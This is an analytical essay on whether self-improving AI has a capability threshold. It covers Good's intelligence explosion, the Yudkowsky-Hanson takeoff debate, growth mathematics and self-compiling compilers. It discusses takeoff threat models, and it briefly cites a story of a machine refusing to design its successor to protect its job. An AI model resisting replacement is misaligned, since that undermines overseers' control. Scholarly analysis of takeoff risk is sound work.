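# What automated program and model optimization reveals about thresholds for recursive self-improvement

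## The question, its origins and four kinds of threshold

In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements also raise its ability to make further improvements. Mathematicians were discussing the idea before artificial intelligence was a named field. The idea usually included a threshold of capability, below which a machine supposedly cannot improve its own design usefully and above which it improves without stopping. Takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it, depends partly on whether such a threshold exists and where it lies.

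Some of the evidence is nearly as old as the argument. Programmers have been writing programs that improve or translate other programs since the 1950s, and some of these programs took themselves as input. In 1958 the US Navy Electronics Laboratory produced the programming language NELIAC, whose compiler could compile itself. Later decades brought programs that search for the best possible sequence of machine instructions, programs that rewrite their own rules of thumb, and automated searches for better machine-learning systems. None of the early programs improved at a runaway pace. They got somewhat better and stopped, or kept improving only while people kept working on them. This could mean that runaway improvement is impossible or that all of these programs were below the threshold, but neither conclusion follows until we specify what the threshold applies to.

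### What it means for a program to improve a program

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. People mostly write programs in languages that use named quantities and formulas, but a processor executes only small operations, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A compiler translates the human-readable version into those operations. An optimizer takes a program and produces another that computes the same results using less time or memory. Suppose a program converts a million prices from dollars to euros and recalculates the exchange rate for each price by dividing the same two figures. An optimizer can detect that the figures never change and move the division ahead of the conversions, so the program does it once instead of a million times. Most modern compilers contain an optimizer. A compiler is also a program, so people can run it on its own code.

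Any such process needs an evaluator, a test that decides whether a proposed change stays. Testing the price converter is easy. Run both versions on the same prices, check that the answers match, and compare the times. Evaluation takes many more runs when the gain is small and the measurement is noisy. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 per cent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions. Playing 10,000 games takes about a day on a home computer. If anything, that is too few games. A program with that edge wins about 5,050 games in 10,000, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 50 in either direction. For the expected edge to reach two standard deviations, the test would need about 40,000 games, assuming no draws.

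The other distinction is between improving at a task and improving at improving. The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that an organization with an aim and a procedure for reaching it learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying is itself a procedure, "of type II", and improving that method is type II learning. For example, practising a sonata makes a pianist better at that sonata, while finding a better way to practise makes the pianist better at learning every later piece.

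An optimizer that detects waste it used to miss has plainly become a better improver. One that only runs twice as fast is harder to classify. If running time limited its search, it can now search further, so the speed-up counts as a gain in its ability to improve. If it had already applied every rule it has, it only finds the same savings sooner.

### Where the idea of a threshold came from

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the threshold its first careful statement in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were published in 1966, after his death. He began from two observations that each seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine should be more complicated than what it builds, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of the other plus rules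 for building it. The second is that living things make copies as complicated as themselves, and over many generations their descendants have become far more complicated. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how involved a thing's purposive operations are, rather than how involved the thing itself is.

He then imagined automata floating in a large container of simple parts, which they could pick up and join. One automaton, a builder, can construct whatever an instruction describes, and another can copy instructions. When the two are joined and given an instruction that describes the combined machine, the builder makes a second body and the copier makes a second instruction. Together these form a complete duplicate. The machine does not have to contain a smaller copy of itself, which would contain a smaller one still, because the same instruction is both carried out and copied. If the instruction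 also describes an extra part, the offspring has something its parent lacked.

Von Neumann concluded that there must be a minimum number of parts, a "critical size", below which automata can make only simpler automata and above which synthesis, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that this number was in the millions for automata built from one or two dozen kinds of elementary part, but admitted that he had neither a good estimate nor a proper definition of complication. People who cite the passage tend to leave out two points. First, he claimed only that an automaton above the critical size *can* make a more complex one, given the right arrangement. This doesn't imply anything about how fast or how often it happens. Second, his claim was about construction, not intelligence.

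Turing (1950) brought intelligence into the question the following year by comparing an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while in a few minds one idea sets off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and said outright that he offered the comparison to produce belief and not as a convincing argument. Still, the comparison puts the threshold at an average of one new idea per idea, above which ideas multiply and below which they die out.

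Good proposed a more practical threshold in a 1951 review of Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. He wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". Programming at that time meant spelling out machine operations by hand, and compilers took over much of that work within about a decade. Machines did begin to do their own programming in this narrow sense, but the change Good had in mind did not follow. People still had to do the harder half of the job, which was deciding what the program should do and how.

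By 1959 Good had also described the intelligence explosion. He predicted that once someone built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He conjectured that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. His forecast about usefulness was wrong, at least for narrow abilities. Programs that recognized speech or played chess were useful for decades without causing an explosion.

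The famous version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. It argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

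The first two steps are hard to fault, since they follow from the definition. The weak step is the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that surpasses every human designer can presumably produce a better design than humans can. But it does not follow that its successor will find the next improvement as large or as easy as the last one, and an explosion requires something like this. Good also thought it fairly probable that if a machine of ordinary human intellect could be built at all, an ultraintelligent one could be built for double the cost. This in effect assumes that returns stay high in exactly the range where the argument depends on them.

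A year later Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked what a program would need before it could start improving itself. In a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he said the program must understand, at least crudely, how it solves problems, and must be able to tell when a change has improved it. He judged that the programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which is the same decline in complexity that von Neumann had described, now observed in software.

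### Self-modification, self-improvement and recursion

Most software that changes itself has nothing to do with an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts such software into three levels. Self-modification is change without improvement. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code at every infection to evade detection software, but their behavior stays the same. Self-improvement makes the software better at its job without changing its basic method. His examples include genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions. They improve quickly at first, then reach diminishing returns as easy improvements run out. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better", to the point where it could replace its original algorithm with a completely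 different one, and do so more than once.

On Yampolskiy's terms, acquiring more hardware is not recursive self-improvement. Almost any program does better with extra memory or a faster processor, but adding these does not make it better at improving itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count. This conflicts with a remark in Good's 1965 paper. Responding to a story in which a machine declines to design its successor for fear of losing its job, Good wrote that the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Yampolskiy's terms make that growth, which is recursive only if the machine also designs the equipment.

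In Yampolskiy's top grade, a truly recursive system would also escape diminishing returns, and its improvements would grow more substantial over time. This combines two separate claims, since a change can make a system better at finding the next change even if that next change is smaller than the last. Turchin uses a looser definition, in which self-improvement is recursive whenever later stages use the results of earlier ones. This has the advantage of leaving open how large the gains are. Turchin also doubts that recursion is needed for a dramatic outcome. An AI might make small, separate gains at some 30 levels, from chips to learning methods to code. If each level improved by only 20 per cent, the gains would multiply to a factor of about 237 without any recursion.

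As of 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software in the top grade. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recast von Neumann's critical size as a question of whether a system has access to a sufficient description of itself. They still judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached that threshold. Both assessments concern systems that improve themselves unaided. Yampolskiy distinguishes this from an indirect form, in which people and software improve the software together. The acceleration that AI laboratories measured in 2026 is indirect in this sense.

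### Four thresholds

Writers on this subject have used "threshold" for at least four different things.

The *usefulness threshold* is the capability below which a system's attempts to improve itself bring no benefit. For example, a program might propose 1,000 edits to its own code every night, of which ten help and 990 do harm, all by the same amount. If its test suite accepts the ten good edits but also a tenth of the bad ones, the program adopts 99 bad edits and gets worse. With a stricter test suite that accepts the same good edits but only one bad edit in a thousand, it adopts about one bad edit and improves, even though its proposals are no better. The usefulness threshold therefore depends on the proposer and the evaluator together, and a programmer can get a system past it by improving only the evaluator.

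The *self-access threshold* is the point at which a system can read, model and change a sufficient description of itself. A virus of the kind Yampolskiy describes might disassemble its own code, identify which instructions depend on each other, reorder the rest, and write out a new version. Such a virus has quite good access to its own code, but it never gets better at anything because it has no evaluator to rank one version above another.

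"Sufficient" is vague here, and I doubt it can be made exact in general. A system's complete model of itself would have to include the model, which would have to include another, and so on, so Turchin asks for a self-model that is accurate but much smaller than the system. Some part of the system also usually stays fixed. Turing asked how a machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules that change in learning are less ambitious ones that hold only temporarily, and he pointed to the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

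The *compounding threshold* is the point at which each round of self-improvement is at least as large as the last. A hill-climber that tunes its own step size falls short of it. Suppose this simple search program is looking for the machine settings that give a factory the highest output. It changes the settings a little, keeps the change if output rises, and tries again. It progresses slowly if its steps are too small and overshoots the best settings if they are too large, so it doubles the step after a run of successes and halves it after a run of failures. With a badly chosen fixed step, it needed 2,000 tries to find the best settings. The first round of tuning reduces that number by 1,500, the second by another 250, and the third by another 50, after which the step size suits the problem and more tuning doesn't help.

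This program has usefully improved its own search method and now needs 200 tries. In Good's terms, it has done some type II learning. The gain ratio, *k*, is the size of each round's improvement divided by the size of the one before. Improvements begin to compound when *k* reaches one, but here *k* is a sixth, then a fifth, then zero. The equations for *k* above and below one come with the mathematics of returns. The program also has little self-access, since it can alter only its step size, and the rule for doubling and halving stays as its programmer wrote it. Yampolskiy gives a similar example of shrinking gains, in which an optimizing program run on its own source code might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and soon nothing. These figures are only illustrative, though Turchin repeats the 20 per cent as something compilers actually obtain.

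A system can also compound slowly. If every round makes a system 10 per cent better at finding improvements, and that gain never shrinks, the system has crossed the compounding threshold. But if each round takes ten years, the system needs more than seventy years to double its ability.

The *full-automation threshold* is the point at which AI can do every part of AI research without people. If a laboratory has ten kinds of work that take equal time, and AI does nine of them instantly while people do the tenth, research runs ten times as fast as before, but the laboratory has not crossed the threshold. Its progress might still compound if the faster research led to large enough discoveries about how to do research. An AI that can do all ten kinds of work but costs more to run than the staff it would replace has crossed the threshold, but the pace of research won't change until the price falls.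 Even if the AI were cheap, the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

Among the four thresholds, compounding implies usefulness, because a system whose gains are real and do not shrink is getting some benefit. Inferring compounding from usefulness, or from full automation, takes a further premise, which the early arguments mostly left unstated. In Good's 1959 conjecture, usefulness and compounding arrive together. His 1965 argument starts from a machine that would be well past full automation and infers compounding from it. Minsky inferred a "rapid evolutionary process" from self-access and a working evaluator. The philosopher David Chalmers later made the premise explicit, and Yampolskiy reports it as the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation of AIs.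 If this is true, a slightly better AI leads step by step to a vastly better one. Whether it is true is an empirical question, and real program-improving programs are one of the few sources of evidence.

### Is human intelligence enough?

In the theory of computation, a universal machine can run any program that any other machine can run. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether learning has a similar "universality", a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and whether human intelligence has reached it. Building a human-level AI would not answer either question, because that AI might build only another equal, and so on forever without any improvement. A machine that thinks like a person but a thousand times faster would not answer them either, because it would get more work done but might still have the same limit on its capability as a person.

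Whether improvement has a ceiling is also separate from whether it compounds. Gains of a half, a third, a quarter and so on shrink every round, so *k* stays below one, yet their total grows without limit. A system could also compound for five rounds and then reach a ceiling.

Hall contrasts universality with what AI researchers called the bootstrap fallacy, the dictum that the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine is mistaken in principle. The dictum followed half a century of attempts in which systems that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, and general systems "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Animals have limits too. Chimpanzees, for example, will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. There is also a theoretical worry that anything that learns quickly does so by favouring some hypotheses over others, and the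 stronger that bias, the narrower the range of things it can learn.

For Hall, the most compelling consideration on the other side is the scientific community. Individual scientists get old and set in their ways, but science as a whole has no known upper bound on what it can learn, and it has kept replacing its own basic assumptions. Science is therefore an existing example of universality, and if people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them. Hall suspects that the average individual may fall just short of universality. He infers that a takeoff would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and would therefore come more slowly than people had imagined.

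I find the argument for universality more convincing than the inference about speed, though it also has a weakness. Hall cites the exponential record of science and technology as evidence of positive feedback, but the number of scientists was growing over the same period, and growth that depends on adding people is weaker evidence that the process feeds itself. The inference about speed is less convincing because a community of scientists is slow to assemble when each scientist takes decades to raise, whereas a program can be copied much faster. On Hall's account, the copies were limited mainly by hardware and software. He estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers of 2007 could have run even one human-level AI. He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming turned out to be one of the first professional skills that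 AI systems acquired.

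## When one gain leads to further gains

Whether self-improvement compounds depends on the gain ratio, *k*. Suppose a program's first round of work on itself yields a gain *g*, and *k* stays constant. The later gains are then *gk*, *gk*², *gk*³ and so on. Multiplying every gain by *k* produces the same list without its first entry, so if *S* is the total of all the gains, *S* − *kS* = *g*. The total is therefore *g*/(1 − *k*) for any *k* from zero up to, but not including, one.

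With a first gain of 10 per cent and a *k* of 0.3, the program gains 10 points, then 3, then 0.9, then 0.27, and so on, for a total of 14.3. After three rounds it is within half a point of that total. If each percentage applies to the already improved program instead of the original, the total is 14.8.

The total rises steeply as *k* approaches one. The same first gain leads to 20 points in all when *k* is 0.5, 100 when it is 0.9, and 1,000 when it is 0.99. When *k* is exactly one, the program gains ten points every round, so the total has no limit. Above one, every round adds more than the last. But the early rounds look much alike when *k* is close to one. After ten rounds the program has gained 65 points if *k* is 0.9, 100 if it is 1, and 159 if it is 1.1. After fifty rounds the figures are 99, 500 and more than 11,000. Someone with noisy measurements of the first few rounds could easily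 put the program on the wrong side of the compounding threshold.

The threshold also depends on how gains are measured. A program that speeds up by 10 per cent of its original speed every round has a *k* of one, and its speed rises in a straight line. Measured against its speed at the start of each round, its gains shrink from 10 per cent to 9.1 and then 8.3, so *k* is below one. Constant percentage gains are a stronger condition and produce exponential growth.

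All this assumes that the program works alone. If people also contribute ten points every round, and each round's gain causes a further gain *k* times as large in the next, the gain per round settles at 10/(1 − *k*), which is about 14 points when *k* is 0.3 and 100 when it is 0.9. Below the threshold of *k* = 1, self-improvement therefore multiplies people's contribution, but the gains shrink toward zero after people stop contributing.

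Nuclear piles behave the same way, and the symbol *k* comes from them. It is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) recounts the first man-made critical reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. As the physicists drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time, the neutron count rose and levelled off at each stop. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches. This time *k* reached 1.0006, and the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

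At that value the neutrons need about 1,150 generations to double. About 0.6 per cent of them come late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons *k* would have been only 0.9946, so the pile could grow no faster than they allowed. Had the prompt neutrons alone reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. *k* therefore determines whether growth continues, at a speed set by the time each round takes. For a self-improving program, a round is the time needed to find, test and install a change. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about money, saying that a return of 0.1 per cent an hour is vastly better than a hundredfold return in a year if the owner can reinvest it. Over a year, the hourly return multiplies the money by about 6,300. For the same reason, he expects an AI to prefer rewriting its code to building chip factories.

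### Reinvesting the interest

Yudkowsky had set out the continuous version of this mathematics five years earlier, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He describes a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. Persuaded to try compound growth, the man buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and announces that his earnings are now raising his earning power. But his income rises only once, to $100,500, and stays there. To get exponential growth, he has to reinvest the interest, and then the interest on that interest. If he held $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the payments, his holding would grow by 4 per cent a year and pass $700,000 after fifty years. Yudkowsky compares the self-optimizing compiler to the single bond, which gives a one-time gain.

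In general, suppose a process yields *y* = F(*t*) after a time *t* of constant effort. If the output then replaces that effort, *y* grows at the rate d*y*/d*t* = F(*y*). The bondholder's steady income gives a straight line, *y* = A*t*. With reinvestment, d*y*/d*t* = A*y*, so *y* grows exponentially, as e^(A*t*).

This notation is confusing because F gives a total in the first equation and a rate in the second. Yudkowsky's other example is clearer. Let *y* be the amount of research that chip designers have done, measured in the time they experience, and let F(*y*) be the chip speed that this research produces. Human designers experience time at a constant pace, so after *t* years the speed is F(*t*). If the designers are instead programs running on the chips they design, chips twice as fast let them do two years of research in one, so research accumulates at the rate F(*y*).

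Suppose chip speed doubles with every 18 months of research. Human designers would keep doubling it every 18 months, while the simulated designers would take 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second and four and a half for the third. The formula for adding up shrinking gains also works for these shrinking times, and gives 18/(1 − 0.5) = 36 months for an infinite number of doublings. If the designers moved to faster chips continuously, instead of waiting for each doubling, it would take 26 months.

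F must flatten out somewhere because infinite speed is physically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this, and also calls the whole scenario unrealistic. But a temporary plateau would delay these designers less than it would delay us. If chip speeds stalled for ten years of research time while the designers ran at 100 times human speed, the stall would last about five weeks of calendar time.

### How the outcome depends on the returns

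An exponential F is a generous assumption. The table gives the long-run behavior for five kinds of returns, leaving out some constants. *C* is a fixed date that depends on the starting point.

| Speed that research *y* produces | Speed over time, human researchers | Total research, self-accelerating researchers | Speed over time, self-accelerating researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln *y* | ln *t* | about *t* ln *t* | about ln *t* |
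| √*y* | √*t* | about *t*²/4 | about *t*/2 |
| *y* | *t* | e^*t* | e^*t* |
| *y*² | *t*² | 1/(*C* − *t*) | 1/(*C* − *t*)² |
| e^*y* | e^*t* | −ln(*C* − *t*) | 1/(*C* − *t*) |

The middle three rows are powers, F(*y*) = *y*^*p*, with *p* equal to a half, one and two. For any *p* other than one, the solution is *y*^(1−*p*)/(1 − *p*) = *t* plus a constant. If *p* is below one, total research grows as *t*^(1/(1−*p*)), which keeps rising but never becomes infinite. If *p* is exactly one, growth is exponential. If *p* is above one, *y*^(1−*p*) shrinks as *y* grows and reaches zero at a finite date, when *y* becomes infinite. The exponent *p* equals the returns parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

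With logarithmic returns, the feedback has little effect. Starting from *y* = 2, self-accelerating researchers reach a speed of about 9.0 after 1,000 units of time, compared with 6.9 for people working at a constant pace. With square-root returns, the feedback has a large effect, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Starting from *y* = 1, the first doubling of total research takes 0.8 units of time and the tenth takes about 19.

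Growth doesn't change abruptly as *p* passes 1. Three systems that start at *y* = 1 with *p* at 0.99, 1 and 1.01 reach about 13,800, 22,000 and 37,600 after ten units of time. The third goes to infinity, but not until time 100. So someone who has crossed a mathematical threshold may be unable to tell for a long time.

### A test for a strong loop

Many processes feed back on themselves to some degree. *Sustained Strong Recursion* tests whether the feedback matters by adding output from outside the process and checking whether the rate of progress goes up. Suppose a bondholder unexpectedly receives $10,000. If he buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, the money makes no long-term difference to his income, but if he invests half of any money he finds, his income rises. The simulated chip designers pass the test, since chips from six doublings ahead would speed up their research 64 times.

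Yudkowsky then applied the test to the real Intel, in response to a critic who had argued that chip progress was already recursive because engineers use computers to design computers. He imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from 2018, or restricting them to machines from 1998. He guessed that chips would double in 17 or 19 months instead of 18, and invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

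A former Intel engineer replied that progress probably rose almost in proportion to computing power. Designers find the circuit paths that limit a chip's speed by simulating its physics, and computing power usually limits how good those simulations are. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster. But making transistors smaller also takes physical experiments, and he conservatively assumed that this part would not speed up at all. Yudkowsky said he had not known how heavily Intel relied on such simulations. The exchange doesn't settle how strong the feedback loop at Intel was, but it shows that guessing is risky, because the same gain can greatly speed up one stage of the work and leave another unchanged, so that the slow stage limits the whole process.

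The test also needs to track how the lead changes over time, because a rise in the rate shows only that a loop exists. Whether the lead fades, lasts or widens is better evidence about the returns than the initial jump. If researchers with square-root returns (*p* = 0.5) are given four times as much finished research as they had at the start, they immediately work twice as fast, but after 100 units of time they are only 4 per cent ahead of where they would otherwise have been. With *p* = 1, they stay four times ahead forever. With *p* = 2, the extra research brings the date of infinite growth forward from time 1 to time 0.25.

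### "Either flatline or blow up"

Yudkowsky drew a much bolder conclusion from this kind of equation, arguing in an essay of 1 December 2008 that a self-improving process should "either flatline or blow up". He thought a slow takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and compared hitting it to flying through a narrow keyhole. A summary reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the likelihood of anything like human-scale progress as "unbelievably low".

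He reasoned from history. Natural selection, at a roughly constant strength, improved our ancestors' brains at a steady or rising pace. People with essentially unchanged brains then improved technology exponentially, or nearly so. He argued that if constant effort produces such progress, using the results to strengthen that effort should make progress much faster, unless the system is too weak to start improving itself.

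Robin Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky had been arguing about related questions in a long series of blog posts, which began on 12 November 2008 with Hanson's post about companies that invent tools. Hanson objected to the new equation because "recursive" could mean two things. If it means accelerating growth, nobody has shown that self-improving AI would be recursive. If it means a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, nobody has shown that such a loop accelerates, and some loops do not. He added that the model left out items found in even the simplest standard growth models.

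Wear and tear is one thing that can stop growth even when gains lead to further gains. Suppose *y* machines produce √*y* new machines a year, while a tenth of the existing ones wear out. Machines make more machines, but growth stops at 100 machines, when ten are built and ten wear out each year. In software, the equivalent of wear is the work of keeping old code running, which increases as the amount of code grows.

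Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither of Hanson's definitions. "Adding a recursion" meant replacing *y* = F(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = F(*y*). He said most AIs would not take off when this happened, and a system whose output was flat could be stuck for a billion years. Hanson answered that if recursion was all or nothing, it made little sense for Yudkowsky to call Douglas Engelbart "not recursive enough". Engelbart invented the computer mouse and hoped to use computers to make people better at building computers. On Yudkowsky's account, his inventions helped engineers, but not enough to produce many further inventions of the same kind. That is a sensible answer, but it makes recursion a matter of degree, so the outcome depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

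Yudkowsky also told Hanson that with "sublinear returns" the self-accelerating version would be slower than the original. His own equation contradicts this. With square-root returns and a start at *y* = 1, speed grows as √(1 + *t*) with human researchers and as 1 + *t*/2 with self-accelerating ones, which is higher for all *t* > 0. His claim holds only while the machine researchers are slower than people. Once they are faster, feedback helps them even if returns diminish.

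The claim that growth must either flatline or blow up fails for the same reason. For every *p* between zero and one, total research grows as *t*^(1/(1−*p*)), which is the square of time when *p* is 0.5 and the tenth power when *p* is 0.9. Such growth never levels off or becomes infinite. It doesn't require a precisely tuned law of diminishing returns, since any *p* in that range produces it. In this family, pure exponential growth does require an exact value, *p* = 1.

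His historical argument is harder to dismiss, but it also has a gap, because the effort behind technology was not constant. If chip speed doubles every 18 months while research effort doubles every three years, each doubling of effort brings two doublings of speed. F is then a power function with *p* = 2, not an exponential. An explosion still follows in this example, and Yudkowsky reports that chip performance did grow faster than Intel's investment. He is much more pessimistic about science as a whole, and suspects that in many fields exponentially growing investment has produced roughly constant progress each year. That corresponds to logarithmic returns, although he attributes much of the problem to social factors that dilute the average researcher's contribution.

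A better version of the keyhole argument concerns timescales. Exponential growth can double in a microsecond or in a million years, and only a small part of that range would look gradual to people. This would be persuasive if the growth rate were drawn at random, but people build these systems and work alongside them. When a program first contributes as much to research as the staff do, progress runs at about twice the staff's pace, which is well within human experience. How quickly progress then accelerates beyond human experience depends on the returns and on the stages of work that do not speed up.

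### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky had recast the dispute as an open problem in economics. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a system gains by using its thinking to acquire more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He laid out three positions.

On the first position, *k* is well below one and self-improvement dies out, because most searches get exponentially harder and an amount of work *w* improves the system only by log *w*. With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work yield a gain of 6, and adding that gain to the next investment raises the yield only to 6.0000026. On the second position, *k* is slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth without runaway improvement in any single system. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson,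 who had predicted that the economy would eventually double at intervals of between a month and a year. On the third position, Yudkowsky's own, *k* is far above one and each round of improvement takes little time.

Returns have followed several patterns in the past. In chess, exponentially more computing power brings steady gains in Elo rating, a scale on which a fixed gap between players means fixed odds of winning. Better algorithms raised ratings far more. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, while using about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no single law of growth to extrapolate, and that people should model the causes behind each curve. Hanson prefers comparisons with measured events. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he compares the idea of a cheap AI project overtaking the world in something like a weekend with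 the last three big jumps in the growth rate, which came with humans, farming and industry. He does not claim that a law of nature makes such jumps alike. Yudkowsky's causal models contain quantities nobody had measured, and Hanson's choice of comparison can determine his answer in advance, so neither method could settle the value of *k*.

The 2013 paper also explains how *k* could rise without a better method. A $1 million innovation that makes a company 1 per cent more efficient is a bad purchase for a $10 million company but a good one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a small improvement to an algorithm yields a larger total gain for an AI that runs on more computers. A system might therefore cross the compounding threshold just by getting more hardware, as a nuclear pile can go critical when someone adds uranium.

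Yudkowsky still expected a "bottleneck or breakthrough", but he now allowed for a border region of minds that improve themselves slowly and steadily. He wrote that this border "need not be wide" and that a mind inside it would be moving towards the explosion. This position is more cautious than the keyhole, but when *p* is below one, a system can improve itself forever without reaching an explosion.

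He thought the threshold for an intelligence explosion was far below Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, so a designer need not surpass people at everything to build something smarter than itself. He set the upper end of the range at an AI with the ability of John von Neumann, running faster and in many copies. If that AI could not improve on its own design, he argued, people could not either. His median guess was well above an improved optimizing compiler and well below the von Neumann AI, though he based it mostly on ignorance of where in that range the threshold lay.

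## One-time gains: compilers that compile themselves

When an ordinary compiler compiles its own code, the gain ratio is exactly zero after the first round. This follows from the definition of a correct compiler, so it holds however good the optimizer is.

A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it compiles, so it can compile its own source code. GCC, the free compiler behind most Linux software, compiles itself when built with the default settings. The *Makefile Targets* page of GCC's manual describes three stages. A compiler already on the machine translates GCC's source code into a working program, stage 1. Stage 1 compiles the same source code to produce stage 2, which compiles it again to produce stage 3. Stages 2 and 3 should match byte for byte, apart from debugging information.

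Suppose the new version has a rule that moves unchanging divisions out of loops, and the old compiler doesn't. Stage 1 can apply the rule to other programs, but its own loops are still wasteful because the old compiler produced them. When stage 1 compiles the compiler's source code, it removes that waste, so stage 2 runs faster. Stage 2 then applies the same rule to the same source code and produces an identical compiler.

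Compiling itself can make a compiler faster once, but it never changes the code that the compiler emits. Let *s* be the compiler's source code, and let S(*x*) be the output that *s* prescribes for an input *x*. Stage 1 is a correct translation of *s*, so it turns any *x* into S(*x*), however slowly. Stage 1 compiles *s* to produce stage 2, so stage 2 is S(*s*). Stage 2 is also a correct translation of *s*, so it turns *s* into S(*s*) as well. Stage 3 and every later stage are therefore identical to stage 2.

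Yampolskiy's illustration, in which an optimizer still gains a little from its second run on itself, therefore overstates the second gain for compilers of this kind, which should be zero. GCC's engineers test for this by comparing stages 2 and 3 of the build. According to GCC's installation notes, a mismatch normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is potentially a serious bug.

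A self-hosting compiler has about as much access to itself as a program can have. It reads its complete source code, analyses it in detail and writes out a new version, yet the gains stop after one round. Access to itself is therefore not enough for gains to compound. The compiler also needs new optimization rules, which it does not get from compiling its own code.

### How large the gain is

The size of the single gain depends on how much better the new optimizer is than the old one. Engineers can increase it with profile-guided optimization. They build a version of the compiler that counts how often each part runs, give it some typical work, and then compile the compiler again using the counts. If a test inside the compiler comes out "yes" 99 times in 100, the rebuilt version can make "yes" the fast path. GCC's installation notes report that this made compiling C programs about 7 per cent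 faster in experiments with version 3.3, which is more than twenty years old.

Clang, a newer compiler built on the LLVM collection of compiler parts, gains more. In *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a study posted on the LLVM developers' forum, profiles made Clang 14 to 15 per cent faster in each release tested, from LLVM 10 to LLVM 20.

Another kind of tool rearranges a program after compilation. *BOLT* (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Facebook built for its data centers. A processor runs fastest when the instructions it needs next are already in its cache, so BOLT uses a profile of the running program to pack the frequently used parts together and move the rarely used parts elsewhere.

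The compiler can't do this as well because it works from a less exact profile. Suppose a short function does one thing with positive numbers and another with negative ones, and the compiler has copied it into two larger functions, one that always passes it positive numbers and one that always passes it negative ones. If the compiler traces its counts back to the original function, they show an even split, and it can't determine which case to put first in either copy. BOLT works on the finished program, where each copy has its own counts.

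Panchenko and colleagues started with a Clang already optimized using profiles and link-time optimization, which improves a program across the boundaries between its files. They recorded a new profile while this Clang compiled GCC, then applied BOLT. The resulting compiler was 15.0 per cent faster at a full build of Clang. For a GCC already optimized using profiles, the gain was 7.45 per cent. BOLT made compilers built without these techniques up to 52.1 per cent faster.

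The improved Clang executed only 0.7 per cent fewer instructions, but it jumped to a different place in the code 44 per cent less often. It did nearly the same work in a better order and produced the same compiled programs sooner. Repeating the cycle with the same training files would mostly produce the same counts, so there is little reason to expect another 15 per cent.

### Proebsting's Law

People have been adding rules to compilers since the 1950s, and the effect on program speed has been modest. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed, partly as a joke, that compiler advances double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. At the time, hardware was improving by about 60 per cent a year.

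*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains how Proebsting arrived at 18 years per doubling. He assumed that optimization makes programs about four times as fast, which is two doublings, and that compiler research had been going on for about 36 years. He picked both figures so that the result would match the 18 months of Moore's Law.

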